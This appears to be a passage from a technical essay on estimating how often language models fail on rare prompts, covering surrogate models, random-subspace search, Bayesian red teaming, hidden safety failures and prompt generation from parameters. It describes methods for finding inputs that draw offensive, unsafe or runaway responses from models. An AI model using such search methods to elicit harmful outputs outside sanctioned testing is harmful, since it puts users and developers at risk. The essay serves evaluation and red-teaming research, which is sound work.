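Some evidence for premise 2 comes from prompt tuning, which looks for a prefix that makes a model better at a task. In *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, Cai, Huang and He (2026) tuned prefixes of 51,200 embedding values for RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, by trying small random changes and moving towards the best ones. This method made good progress in 5,000 evaluations, far fewer than the number of values, which would hardly be possible if similar prefixes had unrelated scores. However, these prefixes did not have to consist of real tokens. With real tokens, a small change in the parameters often leaves the prompt unchanged and a slightly larger one swaps in a different word, so severity stays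 flat and then jumps.

Response length can also jump when a model fails to stop. When Eshra and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B with prompts generated from its own embeddings, the longest 10% of responses started at 440 tokens and the longest 1% at 645. About a third of that 1% reached 20,000. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, they estimated that 0.93% of prompts reached 20,000 tokens and, in a separate run, that 1.5% reached 100,000. The true rate can't be higher for 100,000 tokens than for 20,000, so the difference must be estimation error, but the estimates suggest that most responses that reached 20,000 tokens would have continued to 100,000. In the Korteweg–de Vries test, by comparison, a crest one metre higher was ten times rarer. Unlike a wave crest just below the threshold, a response of 645 tokens may be no closer to failing than one of 100.

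Premise 3 is easy to satisfy in a narrow sense, since a generator map that always picks the nearest token returns a prompt for every setting. But those prompts may be mostly nonsense, and they may not include the prompts that fail in practice. With a descriptor map, the tester may want a combination of features that no prompt in the pool has.

With a generator, premise 4 holds automatically because the tester chooses the distribution. Prompts have no counterpart to the wave spectrum, so a tester using a descriptor would have to estimate the distribution, which they could do by measuring the parameters on last month's traffic. However, traffic changes as users and products change, and there are fewest measurements for rare settings, where rare failures may well be.

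### Why 2, 10 and 200 parameters are different problems

The simplest way to search a space of d parameters is to try ten values of each in every combination, which takes 10^d tests. A quadratic surrogate needs far fewer tests, but it only works if severity is close to a quadratic function of the parameters.

| Parameters d | Tests on a grid with ten values per axis | Minimum runs for a quadratic surrogate |
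|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 66 |
| 200 | 10^200 | 20,301 |

With two parameters, the tester can run the whole grid without a surrogate. With ten, the grid would need as many runs as there were ChatGPT messages in four days of mid-2025, but a surrogate fitted to a few hundred runs may be enough, as it was for the waves. With 200, the grid has more points than there are 40-token prompts, so parametrising those prompts doesn't make an exhaustive search any smaller.

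Surrogates start to work poorly well below 200 parameters. Bayesian optimisation looks for the largest or smallest value of a function by fitting a surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, and using it to choose each new test. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues, 2013) puts the method's practical limit at about 15 to 20 dimensions. In the paper's test with 25 dimensions, it did no better than random search, even though only two dimensions had any effect. A search over 200 parameters therefore needs either more structure or a sampling method in which the number of tests depends mainly on the failure probability instead of on d.

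### Searching a random subspace

Severity might depend on only a few directions, and that would be enough structure for the search. Wang, Zoghi and colleagues proved in *Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) that the searcher doesn't need to know which directions matter. Their method, REMBO, picks a random subspace and runs Bayesian optimisation inside it.

The theorem assumes that a function f of D numbers has a low effective dimension d_e. This means that there is a fixed linear subspace of dimension d_e such that moving x in any direction perpendicular to it leaves f(x) unchanged, and no smaller subspace has this property. Let A be a matrix with D rows and d columns, filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where d ≥ d_e. Then, with probability 1, for every x there is a list y of d numbers with

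f(Ay) = f(x).

A search over y can therefore reach every value that f takes, including the worst, no matter how large D is.

Suppose f depends only on the second of two coordinates, so that D = 2 and d_e = 1, and the random draw gives A = (0.5, −2). The points Ay lie on a sloping line through the origin. To match the value of f at x = (7, 3), take y = −1.5, which gives Ay = (−0.75, 3). The first coordinate differs from that of x, but this doesn't affect f. Every line through the origin works except the horizontal one, and the chance of drawing that is zero.

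The general proof has the same form. Let the columns of Φ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the important subspace. Then f depends on x only through the d_e numbers Φᵀx, and y has to solve

(ΦᵀA) y = Φᵀx.

These are d_e equations in d unknowns. ΦᵀA is a matrix of independent normal draws, so with probability 1 it has full rank and a solution exists.

However, the solution may lie far from the origin, outside the limited region that any real search covers. Hutter and colleagues gave a bound for the case where only d_e of the original coordinates affect the result and each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. With probability at least 1 − ε, some best y lies within a distance d_e/ε of the origin, which is 200 for d_e = 10 and ε = 0.05. In their 25-dimensional test, 13 of 50 searches covered a region that did not contain the best point. Using four random matrices instead of one lowers the chance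 that every search region misses it from 26% to about 0.5%. REMBO then performed just as well with a billion dimensions as with 25, because only two of them affected the result.

REMBO did less well on a real problem without an obvious low effective dimension. Hutter and colleagues tuned a program that recognises body parts in images and has 14 settings, all of which seemed to matter. REMBO with d = 3 beat random search but lost to ordinary Bayesian optimisation over all 14 settings. Letham, Calandra and colleagues (2020), in *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, later identified "several crucial issues and misconceptions" in the use of such subspaces. Hutter and colleagues had already noted that when Ay falls outside the allowed range, REMBO moves it to the nearest allowed point, so values of y that are far apart can test almost the same input.

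### What breaks with tokens

The theorem requires f to have a value at every point Ay. Severity is defined only for real prompts, and Ay almost never matches one exactly. The tester therefore has to round each position to the nearest token, which moves the point in every direction, including those that affect severity.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the only real inputs are (7, 3) and (−1, 1). The point (−0.75, 3) has the right second coordinate, but the nearest real input is (−1, 1), which has the wrong one. Every point on the line is closer to (−1, 1) than to (7, 3), so no choice of y lets the search test (7, 3), even though the theorem's assumption holds and the line passes through the right value of f.

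Hutter and colleagues say they have no proof for discrete inputs. On one discrete problem, though, REMBO tuned the 47 settings of an optimisation program about as well as a method designed for that job. Forty of those settings were yes-or-no choices, whereas each position in a prompt has 50,000 options.

### How many directions matter in a language model

Researchers used random subspaces to find better prompts before anyone used them to look for rare failures. In Black-Box Tuning, Sun and colleagues searched for a helpful prefix within a fixed random subspace of the embedding values. According to Cai and colleagues, this method did well on several language tasks and could match retraining the whole model.

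Cai and colleagues then investigated why it worked. They drew 5,000 random prompts and computed the gradient of the task score for each, which is the direction in which a small change to the prompt changes the score most. They used the distances between neighbouring gradients to estimate how many dimensions the gradients occupy. The estimate levelled off near 250 on all seven tasks as prompts grew from 5 tokens to 100 (5,120 to 102,400 embedding values). This is the best available evidence that the number of important directions need not grow in proportion to prompt length. However, such estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, so the method may account for part of the levelling off.

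The second experiment was less favourable to compression. For prompts of 5 tokens, it compared a search over all 5,120 values with a search in a random subspace of 500 dimensions, with 10,000 evaluations each. The subspace search ended with a worse score on all seven tasks. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, its error measure was 0.031, against 0.007 for the full search. If all the important directions lay in one fixed subspace of 250 dimensions, then by the theorem a random subspace of 500 would contain an equally good prompt. Perhaps the important directions change from prompt to prompt, so that no single flat subspace contains them. Or the random subspace may have contained a good prompt that was too far out for the search to find.

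Token embeddings also occupy few dimensions. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) found this for the Pythia models, and *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) reports that the 32,016 tokens of Llemma-7B lie on pieces with at most 14 dimensions, inside a 4,096-dimensional space. At 14 parameters per token, though, a 40-token prompt would still need 560. The pieces also meet at corners, where a gradual change in the parameters may not produce a gradual change in the tokens. These figures describe where the tokens lie and don't measure how a model responds to them.

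Other studies look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt, and their results seem to conflict. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how activations varied over 200 prompts and found only 57 to 63 active directions out of 4,096 in a Llama model, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. With only 200 prompts, the count could hardly have been much higher than 200. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), 30 directions in a space of about 5,000 dimensions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation, but every prompt had the same format of five worked examples and a question.

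By contrast, Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimated that about 1,990 of the 2,304 directions at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B affect its output on general text. That estimate is very rough. Its interval runs from 545 to 5,130, even though the layer has only 2,304 dimensions. A second measure, which gives less weight to weak effects, came to about 280 directions.

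The low counts and the high one can both be right because they measure different things. The low counts measure how far activations spread when a model reads ordinary prompts. For the high count, Sarkar and Deka estimated which directions change the output when activations move along them, whether or not ordinary prompts move them far. In the model *ReasonCACHE* (2026) studied, for example, the internal vectors that ordinary inputs produce lie mostly in a small subspace. But when it trained extra vectors to improve the model's reasoning, without confining them to that subspace, 80% of their mass fell outside it.

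None of these studies measured response length or looked at prompts that fail, so we don't know how many directions change severity. The *ReasonCACHE* result is a reason not to estimate that number from ordinary prompts alone, because a rare failure might depend on a direction that ordinary prompts hardly use.

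## Choosing which prompts to test from their measured features

A tester who has a pool of prompts and a descriptor map can use the same loop as the wave engineers. The tester first uses the map to describe every prompt with a list of numbers. They then run the language model on a few prompts, fit a surrogate to the results, use the surrogate to choose the next prompts, and repeat these steps until they run out of budget.

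The list of numbers usually comes from an embedding model, a separate neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It returns one list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers for the entire prompt, whatever its length, whereas a language model has one embedding for each token.

That is far more than the 15 to 20 numbers Bayesian optimisation usually handles. The loop can still work, probably because it only has to rank the prompts in the pool, many of which have close neighbours with informative results.

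### Bayesian red teaming

Red teaming means looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used the loop to find inputs that made chatbots give offensive replies. Its input pools ranged from 63,000 lines of recorded dialogue to a million lines written by a language model. A classifier scored each reply from −1 to 1, and a score above zero counted as a failure.

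Lee and colleagues began with a random sample and fitted a Gaussian process to the scores. They then ran the inputs with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which an input should beat a reference score, counting any shortfall as zero. An input ranks high if its predicted score is high or very uncertain. They also subtracted a penalty for resembling failures already found, so that the search would not return many versions of the same failure.

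Each search could test up to 20,000 inputs. In the million-line pool, 0.8% of randomly chosen inputs made the chatbot BlenderBot-3B fail, so random testing found about 160 failures. Of the inputs the search chose, 10.3% caused failures, or about 2,060. That is roughly a quarter of all the failures in the pool, found by testing 2% of it. The relative gain was smaller in a pool where failures were common, with 25.2% of random inputs causing failures and 50.2% of those the search chose.

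Lee and colleagues also tried a much simpler descriptor, the offensiveness of the input itself. In a pool of 500,000 lines, testing the most offensive inputs gave a failure rate of 41.5%, compared with 11.4% for the search based on embeddings and 52.5% for the two combined. A single feature chosen with the failure in mind was therefore more useful in that pool than the whole embedding. A comparable feature for endless output might be whether the prompt asks for structured output, as in Chen and Wang's tests.

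### Learning from earlier models

Lee and colleagues started each search knowing nothing about where the failures were. Developers often know something, because earlier models have already answered the same test questions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use those results in *ProEval* to inform the Gaussian process before the search begins. They tested the method with 16 models and nine benchmarks, including arithmetic problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) and law exam questions (part of MMLU). The severity is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

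Their most effective description of a question ignores its text. It consists of the scores of N earlier models on that question, measured from their average:

φ(x) = (y₁ − m, …, y_N − m) / √(N − 1),

where y_i is the score of model i and m is the average score. The kernel multiplies the descriptions of two questions entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives the covariance of their scores, which is positive if the same models tend to fail both questions.

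Suppose there are five earlier models. Models 1 and 2 failed questions A and B, while models 3 and 4 failed question C. Before any tests, the predicted failure probability of each question is 0.4. The covariance of A with itself and with B is 0.3, and its covariance with C is −0.2. If the new model fails A, and the noise variance is 0.1, the predictions become

B: 0.4 + 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.85,

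C: 0.4 − 0.2/(0.3 + 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.10.

The new model has made the same mistake as models 1 and 2, so it will probably share their other mistakes too.

Predictions based on this description miss any failure that is new to the latest model, which matters when searching for rare failures. If every earlier model passed a question, its average and every entry of φ are zero. The predicted failure probability is then exactly zero, with no uncertainty, and no result on any other question can change it.

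For questions that earlier models have not answered, Huang and colleagues use a text embedding instead, either unchanged or adjusted by a small network trained on old results. Because a dissimilar earlier model can increase the estimation error up to a hundredfold, they group models by their results on other benchmarks and use only earlier models from the new model's group. They give no estimate if the group has fewer than three members.

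The method estimates the average failure rate on a benchmark by averaging the surrogate's predictions over all the questions. It then tests the question that would most reduce the uncertainty of that average. When the method used the scores of earlier models, its estimate often came within one percentage point of the true rate after one or two tests. Across four benchmarks, the competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many tests to get that close.

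The text embeddings did much worse. The table shows the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, after testing 1% of each benchmark. For GSM8K, that is 13 of the 1,319 questions.

| Basis of the estimate | GSM8K | StrategyQA | MMLU law | Benchmarks on which it beat random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 | – |
| Text embedding | 1.8 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 2 of 9 |
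| Adjusted text embedding | 4.4 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 4 of 9 |
| Scores of earlier models | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 9 of 9 |

Most of the saving therefore comes from knowing similar models' results on the same questions. Those results are hard to get for a large pool of new prompts, since running several earlier models on all of them would take more work than running the new model alone.

Huang and colleagues also prove that their estimate is unbiased and derive a bound on its error. Both results assume that all the models' scores come from the same Gaussian process. The bound is informative only if there are more earlier models than questions. Their benchmarks have at least 700 questions, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

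Other work on selecting test questions also aims to estimate an average. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used small language models to choose test questions for larger models, which typically reduced the error in estimated performance by 25% to 50%. Neither result helps much with rare failures. An error of one percentage point is acceptable when 7% of answers are wrong, but it is 100 times a failure probability of 10^-4.

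### Selecting likely failures and writing new ones

To find failures, Huang and colleagues use a different selection rule. A question qualifies if

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ τ,

where μ and σ are the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty, as before, and β controls how speculative the search is. Among the qualifying questions, they test the one with the largest σ. Šehić and colleagues chose wave records close to the threshold because they wanted to classify every record correctly. This rule instead looks for questions that probably fail but differ from those already tested.

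Searching a fixed pool can find only the failures already in it, so the method can also generate new questions. It gives a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, several questions that the surrogate predicts the tested model will fail and asks for a harder one with the same features. Without an assigned topic, Gemini 3 Pro tends to stay on the same subject, so a further version of the method assigns one for each new question, favouring topics that have produced failures or that it has rarely tried.

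The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in runs of 100 tests. The selected questions come from a surrogate that uses unadjusted text embeddings.

| Source of the questions | Arithmetic | Yes-or-no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Selection from the pool | 30.0% | 48.0% |
| Written without examples | 7.3% | 30.3% |
| Written from random examples | 6.3% | 22.3% |
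| Written from selected examples | 27.7% | 40.3% |
| Written from selected examples, on an assigned topic | 31.3% | 26.0% |

The comparison between random and selected examples is the most informative, because the writer and its instructions were otherwise the same. Selection raised the failure rate from 6.3% to 27.7% in arithmetic and from 22.3% to 40.3% in reasoning. The surrogate had therefore learned something about which questions are hard for the model, even though embeddings gave poor estimates of the average failure rate. Selection is easier than estimating the average because the top of the ranking only has to contain more failures than the rest, while a good average needs predictions that are roughly accurate for all questions.

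Assigning topics made little difference in arithmetic, but in reasoning it lowered the failure rate to 26.0%, below the rate for questions written without examples. Huang and colleagues also checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote them, had given the wrong reference answer to eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of those eight, so the automatic score missed five real failures.

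### Prompts that pass five times

A better test of what descriptors can predict is to remove the prompts that fail easily and see whether a surrogate can still find failures among the rest. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) did this with 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five responses to each prompt with random decoding, then 150 responses to each in a separate run. A prompt had a hidden failure if none of its first five responses was unsafe but at least one of the 150 was.

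Testing a prompt with five responses often misses occasional failures. A prompt that fails on 1% of responses has a 95% chance of passing five times and a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150. Broadwater and Broadwater found failures in 790 of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had passed five times (16.0%) and in 214 of Gemma's 5,610 (3.8%). The overall share of unsafe responses hardly changed between the two runs, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and staying at 0.63% for Gemma. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to measure how often the models failed overall, but not to identify which prompts could fail.

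Their descriptor map returns 1,059 numbers, made up of a 1,024-number text embedding and 35 simple measurements such as length, punctuation, reading level and the presence of certain words. The surrogate is a set of small decision trees, fitted only to the results of the first five responses. To score a prompt, they used a surrogate fitted without that prompt or any others with the same purpose, so the score could not rely on a near copy in the fitting data.

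| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures among all prompts that passed five times | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Hidden failures among the top-ranked 10% | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of all hidden failures found in the top 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Share that a random 10% would contain | 10% | 10% |
| Share that a perfect ranking would put in the top 10% | 62% | 100% |

The features help predict failures, since choosing prompts at random would rarely do this well. But they leave most of the variation unexplained. Testing the top-ranked 10% of prompts missed three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's. Even in Qwen's top-ranked group, most prompts passed all 150 times.

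The useful features also differed between the models. Choosing prompts by the 35 text measurements alone was 2.48 times as good as chance for Qwen, almost as good as using the full description, but only 1.12 times as good as chance for Gemma. Testing the longest prompts first was worse than chance for Qwen and 1.64 times as good as chance for Gemma. A tester therefore cannot safely assume that a descriptor that works for one model will work for another.

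Errors in the labels add some doubt. A language model decided which responses were unsafe, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with a human rater 80% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.598 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Wrong labels matter more in the 150-response run, because one is enough to create a hidden failure. If the automatic rater wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 1,000 at random, 14% of flawless prompts would appear to fail. Gemma's figure was 3.8%, so random errors are probably rarer than one in 1,000. The automatic rater may still consistently misjudge responses to certain kinds of prompt, in which case the surrogate has partly learned to predict the rater's mistakes.

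### Do similar prompts fail together?

The loop depends on premise 2, gradual change in severity. Broadwater and Broadwater tested this directly with a baseline without a fitted surrogate. They ranked each prompt by the fraction of the 20 prompts with the most similar embeddings that had failed in the first five responses. This was 2.31 times as good as chance for Qwen and 1.82 times for Gemma, close to the decision trees' 2.54 and 1.87. Prompts with similar meanings tend to share failures, and the surrogate captured little beyond that.

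Other researchers have measured how often a model gives different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. An embedding model is likely to place two such prompts close together, so the surrogate will predict nearly the same severity for both.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding, which rules out chance as the cause of a changed answer. Of the two kinds of change tested, writing the numbers in a problem differently was more disruptive for all three models. For Mistral-7B, it changed the outcome in 63.1% of cases, compared with 27.3% for the other kind. Rewording can have just as large an effect on whole benchmarks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 percentage points apart, and another, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing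 changed which models performed best. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), earlier work found that the worst wordings harm even strong models and are often unpredictable.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It reworded 262 questions about which of two problems to deal with first, using automated checks that the meaning was unchanged. None of the four models it tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. However, it compared overall rates, which stay the same if rewording changes as many answers in one direction as in the other. The surrogate would still be wrong about each prompt whose answer changed.

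These findings are compatible with the results on neighbouring prompts, because similar prompts can have similar chances of failing even when their individual results differ. A surrogate can learn those chances from embeddings, but it can't learn which wording of a question will fail unless the embedding records the relevant detail.

Sensitivity to format is less of a problem if it is systematic, because a tester who knows that a model struggles with numbers written as words can add that feature to the description. Most of these measurements also concern wrong answers, often from older or smaller models. They do not show how much rewording a prompt changes the length of the response.

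### What a graded severity adds

Premise 2 also requires a severity score that varies among prompts that don't cause a failure. Suppose the failure probability is 10^-4 and severity is scored only as 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. After 1,000 random tests, the chance that every result is a pass is 90%. A surrogate fitted to 1,000 zeros predicts zero everywhere. Its uncertainty is larger for prompts far from those already tested, so it can only help spread the tests out. Until the first failure is found, the search is little better than direct sampling.

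Pass/fail scores worked for ProEval because failures were common enough. At a failure rate of 7%, the first 100 random tests contain about seven failures to learn from. Results from earlier models also help, because a question that three out of five models failed starts with a predicted severity of 0.6 instead of zero.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, turn pass/fail results into a graded signal by averaging them. They build a tree of test questions in which each new question is a variation on an earlier one or a move to a new topic. For each question v, they record N(v), the number of new questions derived from it or its descendants, and the fraction p̂(v) of those that the model failed. At each branch below a question u, they follow the question with the highest value of

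p̂(v) + β√(log N(u) / N(v)).

This favours parts of the tree where failures are frequent and parts the search has rarely visited. In their experiments with 12 models, between 31% and 90% of the generated questions led to wrong answers, so p̂ quickly became informative. If every question passes, p̂ is zero throughout the tree and only the number of visits guides the search.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues also note that embeddings of the prompt alone group failures by topic, not by the kind of mistake, so they add a description of the mistake before computing the embedding. This helps developers sort failures they have already found, but it can't help them choose which untested prompts to try, because nobody has seen the model's mistakes on those prompts yet.

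Response length is already a graded severity for endless output, though it may not show how close a response came to failing. For failures without a natural scale, a tester can try to construct one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, do this with embeddings of known failures and known successes. In the simplest version, they find the centre of each group, μ_bad and μ_good, and measure how far an embedding z lies along the line from one to the other:

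G(z) = (z − μ_good) · (μ_bad − μ_good) / |μ_bad − μ_good|.

If the successes are centred on (0, 0) and the failures on (3, 4), the line has direction (0.6, 0.8). An input at (1, 2) scores 2.2 and one at (3, 1) scores 2.6, while the centre of the failures scores 5. Both inputs may be successes, but the second counts as closer to failure because its score is higher. Wang, Dong and colleagues use such scores for subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a sequence of less rare ones. They keep the top-scoring tenth of the inputs, generate new inputs that score at least as high, and repeat.

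The experiment with a reliable reference uses a model that classifies images of handwritten digits after small random changes to their pixels. Direct sampling gives an average failure probability of about 4.03 × 10^-3. The five best embedding scores gave estimates between 4.02 and 4.03 × 10^-3, whereas subset simulation with a handmade score gave 9.64 × 10^-3. This is good evidence that a learned score can be accurate, although at that average rate direct sampling needs only about 25,000 runs for a relative standard error of 0.1.

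The other experiment tests a language model but doesn't search for rare failing prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues compute the score from the model's response, so it measures severity and isn't available until someone has run the prompt. The responses came from deliberate attempts to obtain unsafe answers, which succeeded in roughly 5% to 25% of cases. To represent ordinary traffic, the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed fraction of users who make such attempts, for example one in 1,000, which is why the resulting probability is small. The best score matched the reference figures with an average error of 2.6%, but a score that had been among the best for images was off by 56.6%, so a tester can't assume that a good score for one system will suit another.

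Any score of this kind also needs some labelled failures. It can help a tester find more failures of a known kind or estimate how common they are, but a tester who has never seen a particular failure cannot compute μ_bad for it.

### Rare or only uncommon

The table compares the failure rate of prompts chosen at random with that of prompts chosen using a surrogate. For the study of hidden failures, the rate is the share of prompts that failed at least once in 150 responses.

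| Study and pool | Random choice | Guided choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, million-line pool | 0.8% | 10.3% | 13 times |
| Lee and colleagues, pool with the most failures | 25.2% | 50.2% | 2.0 times |
| Huang, Zeng and colleagues, arithmetic | 7.0% | 30.0% | 4.3 times |
| Huang, Zeng and colleagues, yes-or-no reasoning | 17.3% | 48.0% | 2.8 times |
| Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen | 16.0% | 40.8% | 2.5 times |
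| Broadwater and Broadwater, Gemma | 3.8% | 7.1% | 1.9 times |

None of these failures is rare. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 0.8%, testing about 375 random prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The hidden failures come closest to being rare, because a prompt may fail only once in 150 responses, but this is largely due to chance variation between responses to the same prompt, and the prompts themselves were easy to find.

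There is also little reason to expect the same gains for rare failures. Lee and colleagues could train their surrogate on failures almost immediately, since about one random input in 125 failed. At a failure probability of 10^-7, direct sampling needs about 30 million prompts. Even if the largest gain in the table applied from the start, the search would still need about 2.3 million.

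## Generating prompts from a few parameters

A generator map lets a tester write new prompts instead of choosing them from a pool. The simplest kind is a template, a fixed text with slots for a few words and numbers.

### Word problems with slots

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses nine templates made from school arithmetic problems. In one, a juggler has a number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. The model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are. The slots hold the juggler's name, the number of balls, the two fractions and a few other details. Each template produces about 100,000 prompts, and the failure probability is the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn uniformly from them.

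They tested three small models with random decoding: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. To filter out one-off mistakes, they took the most common answer among K responses to the same prompt, with K between 4 and 24. A prompt fails if that answer is wrong or there is a tie.

The failures clustered around a few slot values. On the juggling template, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures had 2/7 as the fraction of blue balls. When half of 168 balls were golf balls and 2/7 of those were blue, the model answered 12 instead of 24. In another template, the model has to find the number of teaspoons of sugar, given the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, such as 15:1, and their combined total. In 86% of Qwen2.5-Math's failures on it, the water term of the ratio was 1. With that value, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, though it only had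 to apply the ratio.

A tester who knew about the 2/7 problem could run more prompts with that value and correct for the extra sampling. This is importance sampling. If P(z) is the original probability of the slot values z, and P′(z) is the probability with which the tester draws them, the estimate from N prompts is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) · P(zᵢ)/P′(zᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose a slot has 20 equally likely values, and the model fails on 5% of the prompts with one of them and on none of the others. The failure probability is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so 1,000 direct samples contain 2.5 failures on average. If the tester draws the bad value half the time, 1,000 prompts contain about 25 failures. Each counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which gives 25 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.0025. The average is the same, but the estimate now rests on ten times as many failures.

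Kim and colleagues find the bad values with the cross-entropy method. They start with every value equally likely. In each of ten rounds, they run a batch of prompts and move each slot's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the mix of values among the failures, weighting each failure by P/P′. They then blend the result with the original distribution so that every prompt can still come up.

In most cases, this more than halved the number of tests needed for a given precision. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini with K = 16 on a template where it repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. With K = 4, the reduction on the same template was only 1.06-fold, probably because one-off mistakes hid the systematic one. The number of tests barely fell where failures were common and spread out. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the batch sizes that turned out to work best.

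Pass/fail scores cause the same difficulty for the cross-entropy method as for a surrogate. If a batch contains no failures, the slot probabilities don't change. GPT-OSS-20B failed on about 0.025% of the prompts from one template, so a batch of 500 would usually contain no failures and a batch of 10,000 would contain two or three. For some pairs of model and template, a million tests produced no failures.

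Earlier work has searched over readable features. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, used reinforcement learning to choose an attribute, a profession and a place for prompts to an image generator. They wanted to find the worst results, not to estimate how often such results occur. Each of the three slots had three options, so there were only 27 combinations, few enough to try them all.

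A template shows developers exactly which value causes a failure, but it only covers the kind of prompt its author had in mind. RARETRAP builds prompts from arbitrary tokens, so nobody has to choose the kind of prompt in advance.

### From 200 numbers to 40 tokens

RARETRAP starts with a vector z of d = 200 numbers, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each position ℓ from 1 to 40, it computes a point in the space of token embeddings:

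e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z.

The embeddings come from a reference model, which can be a small open model such as Qwen3-0.6B or the tested model itself. Eshra and colleagues call the reference model the surrogate, but it doesn't predict severity. The sizes below are for embeddings of 4,096 numbers each.

| Factor | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| z | 200 numbers | Holds the parameters, which all 40 positions share |
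| R_ℓ | 200 × 200 | Rotates z by a different random rotation at each position |
| Q | 4,096 × 200 | Places the rotated vector in a random 200-dimensional subspace of the embedding space |
| C^(1/2) | 4,096 × 4,096 | Stretches the result along the directions in which real token embeddings vary most |
| μ | 4,096 numbers | Centres the result on the average token embedding |

C is the covariance matrix of the reference model's token embeddings. Without the rotations R_ℓ, every position would get the same point, and the prompt would be one token repeated 40 times. RARETRAP draws Q and the rotations once and keeps them fixed, so reproducing a result requires the same matrices.

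RARETRAP then rounds each point to the nearest real token:

x_ℓ = the token x that minimises |e_ℓ − E(x)|²,

where E(x) is the embedding of x. It joins the 40 tokens into a text and sends the text to the tested model. That model splits the text according to its own vocabulary, possibly into more or fewer than 40 tokens. Because RARETRAP only needs the response, it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

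A small example shows how one vector determines several tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with two-number embeddings: "red" at (2, 1), "tree" at (−2, 1) and "on" at (0, −2). The embeddings average to the origin, and the standard deviations of their first and second numbers are about 1.6 and 1.4, so C^(1/2) multiplies the first number by 1.6 and the second by 1.4. With d = 2, there is nothing to compress, so Q can be left out. Let R₁ leave z unchanged and R₂ rotate it by 90 degrees.

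For z = (1, 0.5), the first position gets the point (1.6, 0.7), which is nearest to "red". The turned vector is (−0.5, 1), so the second position gets (−0.8, 1.4), which is nearest to "tree". The prompt is "red tree". Changing z to (1, −0.5) moves both points, but only the second point's nearest token changes, so the prompt becomes "red red".

Each prompt therefore corresponds to a flat-sided region of the parameter space, and its probability is the chance that z lands there. Under greedy decoding, z determines the prompt, which determines the response, so there is no hidden variation, unlike with the ten wave statistics. The search can still miss failing prompts that the map does not produce.

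### How subset simulation works

If the failure probability is 10^-4, 1,000 random prompts will probably include no failures, but some will have longer responses than usual. Subset simulation uses those prompts as starting points. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed the method to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) introduces it with coin tosses. Ten heads in a row are rare, but the chance of heads on each toss is 1/2, which is easy to measure. Multiplying the ten halves gives the probability of ten heads, 1/1,024.

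For prompts, the events are rising severity thresholds b₁ < b₂ < … < b_m < τ, and

p = P(s ≥ b₁) × P(s ≥ b₂ | s ≥ b₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ b_m).

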